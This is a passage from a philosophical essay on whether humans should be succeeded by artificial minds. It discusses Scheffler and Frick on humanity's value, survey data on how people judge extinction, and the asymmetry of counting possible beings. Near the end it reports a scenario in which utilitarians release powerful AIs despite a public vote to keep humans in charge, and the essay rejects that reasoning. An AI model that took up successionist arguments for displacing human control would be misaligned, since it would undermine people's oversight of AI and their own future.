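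Samuel Scheffler gives a less metaphysical reason for wanting humanity to go on. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in what they do. A scientist might see little point in starting work on a treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and even reading or music might seem emptier. He concludes that much of what we value depends on others living after us. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that many of us love humanity and want it to continue for its own sake.

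The first of these reasons rests on a guess about how people would feel, and in case B they have at least chosen their situation. Artificial heirs could also make it less bleak. A violin maker might be content if the heirs went on playing her instruments after the last human violinist had died. But someone who loves humanity would not be content, just as a father who misses his son is not consoled by a more gifted lodger. A contributor to the online discussion *There are two moral worldviews* sees no reason to think that a personal preference for having descendants has anything to do with what is right. Even so, that preference is a good reason not to agree to case B.

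Frick's account of the asymmetry gives the happiness of future people no weight of its own, so he needs another reason for humanity to survive. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he finds it in the value of humanity itself. People who value a language want it to survive, but they don't try to produce as many speakers as possible. On this view, heirs designed from scratch would be a poor substitute for humanity, as Esperanto would be for Latin, even though it is easier to learn. Descendants who developed gradually from human life, as in some versions of case D, might preserve more of what Frick values, much as Italian preserves something of Latin.

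The value that Lavazza and Vilaça want heirs to carry on also belongs to humans collectively. They call it absolute and think the heirs should at least be conscious or rational. But no individual holds this value, so its loss could be terrible even if no one was treated as replaceable.

If everyone's consent is real and continues, case B does not violate anybody's dignity. I still think Scheffler and Frick give good reasons not to choose it. A person can weigh these reasons against her wish to be childless or her hopes for the heirs, but the reasons don't entitle anyone to make that choice for her.

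### How people judge extinction

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He saw a greater difference between the second and third than between the first and second, because only the third ends humanity's future. He thought most people would hold the opposite view.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced Parfit's war with an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible. They asked participants to rank the outcomes, and then asked those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last which difference was greater. Someone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups saw different versions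 of the question, with these results:

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It sterilises people but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

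Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it. The sterilisation result supports this in Britain, but the American difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In this group, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder of the long term.

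The sterilisation version is the closest to case B, but a catastrophe sterilises people without their consent, and no heirs follow. The utopia version is ambiguous evidence for a successionist, who might argue that people mainly care about having a wonderful future, which artificial minds could provide. The participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, so some may have minded the loss of humans and others the loss of happiness or of Shakespeare's works. Artificial heirs might preserve the last two.

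A later study points to the same uncertainty. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Artificial heirs could save much of the progress, and case B would avoid the painful deaths. But most participants had imagined a catastrophe full of suffering, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think of a peaceful ending.

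"Population Ethical Intuitions" (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments in which participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against the procreation asymmetry as a description of ordinary opinion, though not necessarily against Frick's defence of it. It also doesn't show that people would give up their own place to make room for new people.

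There is little direct evidence of what people think about successors. In the Blue Rose survey that Teslo describes, 45% of Americans wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, but that answer, too, is about building AI, not replacing people. AI Frontiers cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates from his own impressions of the field that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival.

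### Counting possible beings on one side only

Suppose a planner says that 8 billion people have no right to stand in the way of a trillion happy minds. Her majority depends on counting minds that will exist only if her plan goes ahead while leaving out the humans who will exist only if it doesn't. Bostrom once gave 10¹⁶ lives of normal length as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. If possible humans count in the same way as possible minds, there are ten thousand of them for every mind in her plan. If possible beings don't count, only the 8 billion living people do.

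She could answer that computers might one day run far more than 10¹⁶ minds. This would make her consistent, but she would then be comparing totals and could no longer say that people are wronging a majority, because a majority consists of beings who exist or will exist.

Minds that will exist regardless of what we decide about human control deserve the same consideration as future humans. If a company has already arranged to switch on a million artificial persons in January, those persons have claims to decent treatment, just like the babies due that month. Bentham's Bulldog's objection that human control would disenfranchise most future minds has some force for them, but none for minds that will exist only if people first give up control. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians release powerful AIs anyway because they think obeying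 the vote would sacrifice too much future wellbeing. The utilitarians would be overruling living voters for the sake of beings who might never exist.

Opponents of replacement make the reverse mistake when they say that case B would rob billions of unborn children of their lives, but see no such loss when nobody builds an artificial mind. If the children have a claim to exist, it is hard to see why possible artificial persons would not. Someone who wants humanity to continue can give reasons that don't depend on the claims of children nobody has conceived, such as that she loves humanity, or that her own work would mean less to her if no one came after.
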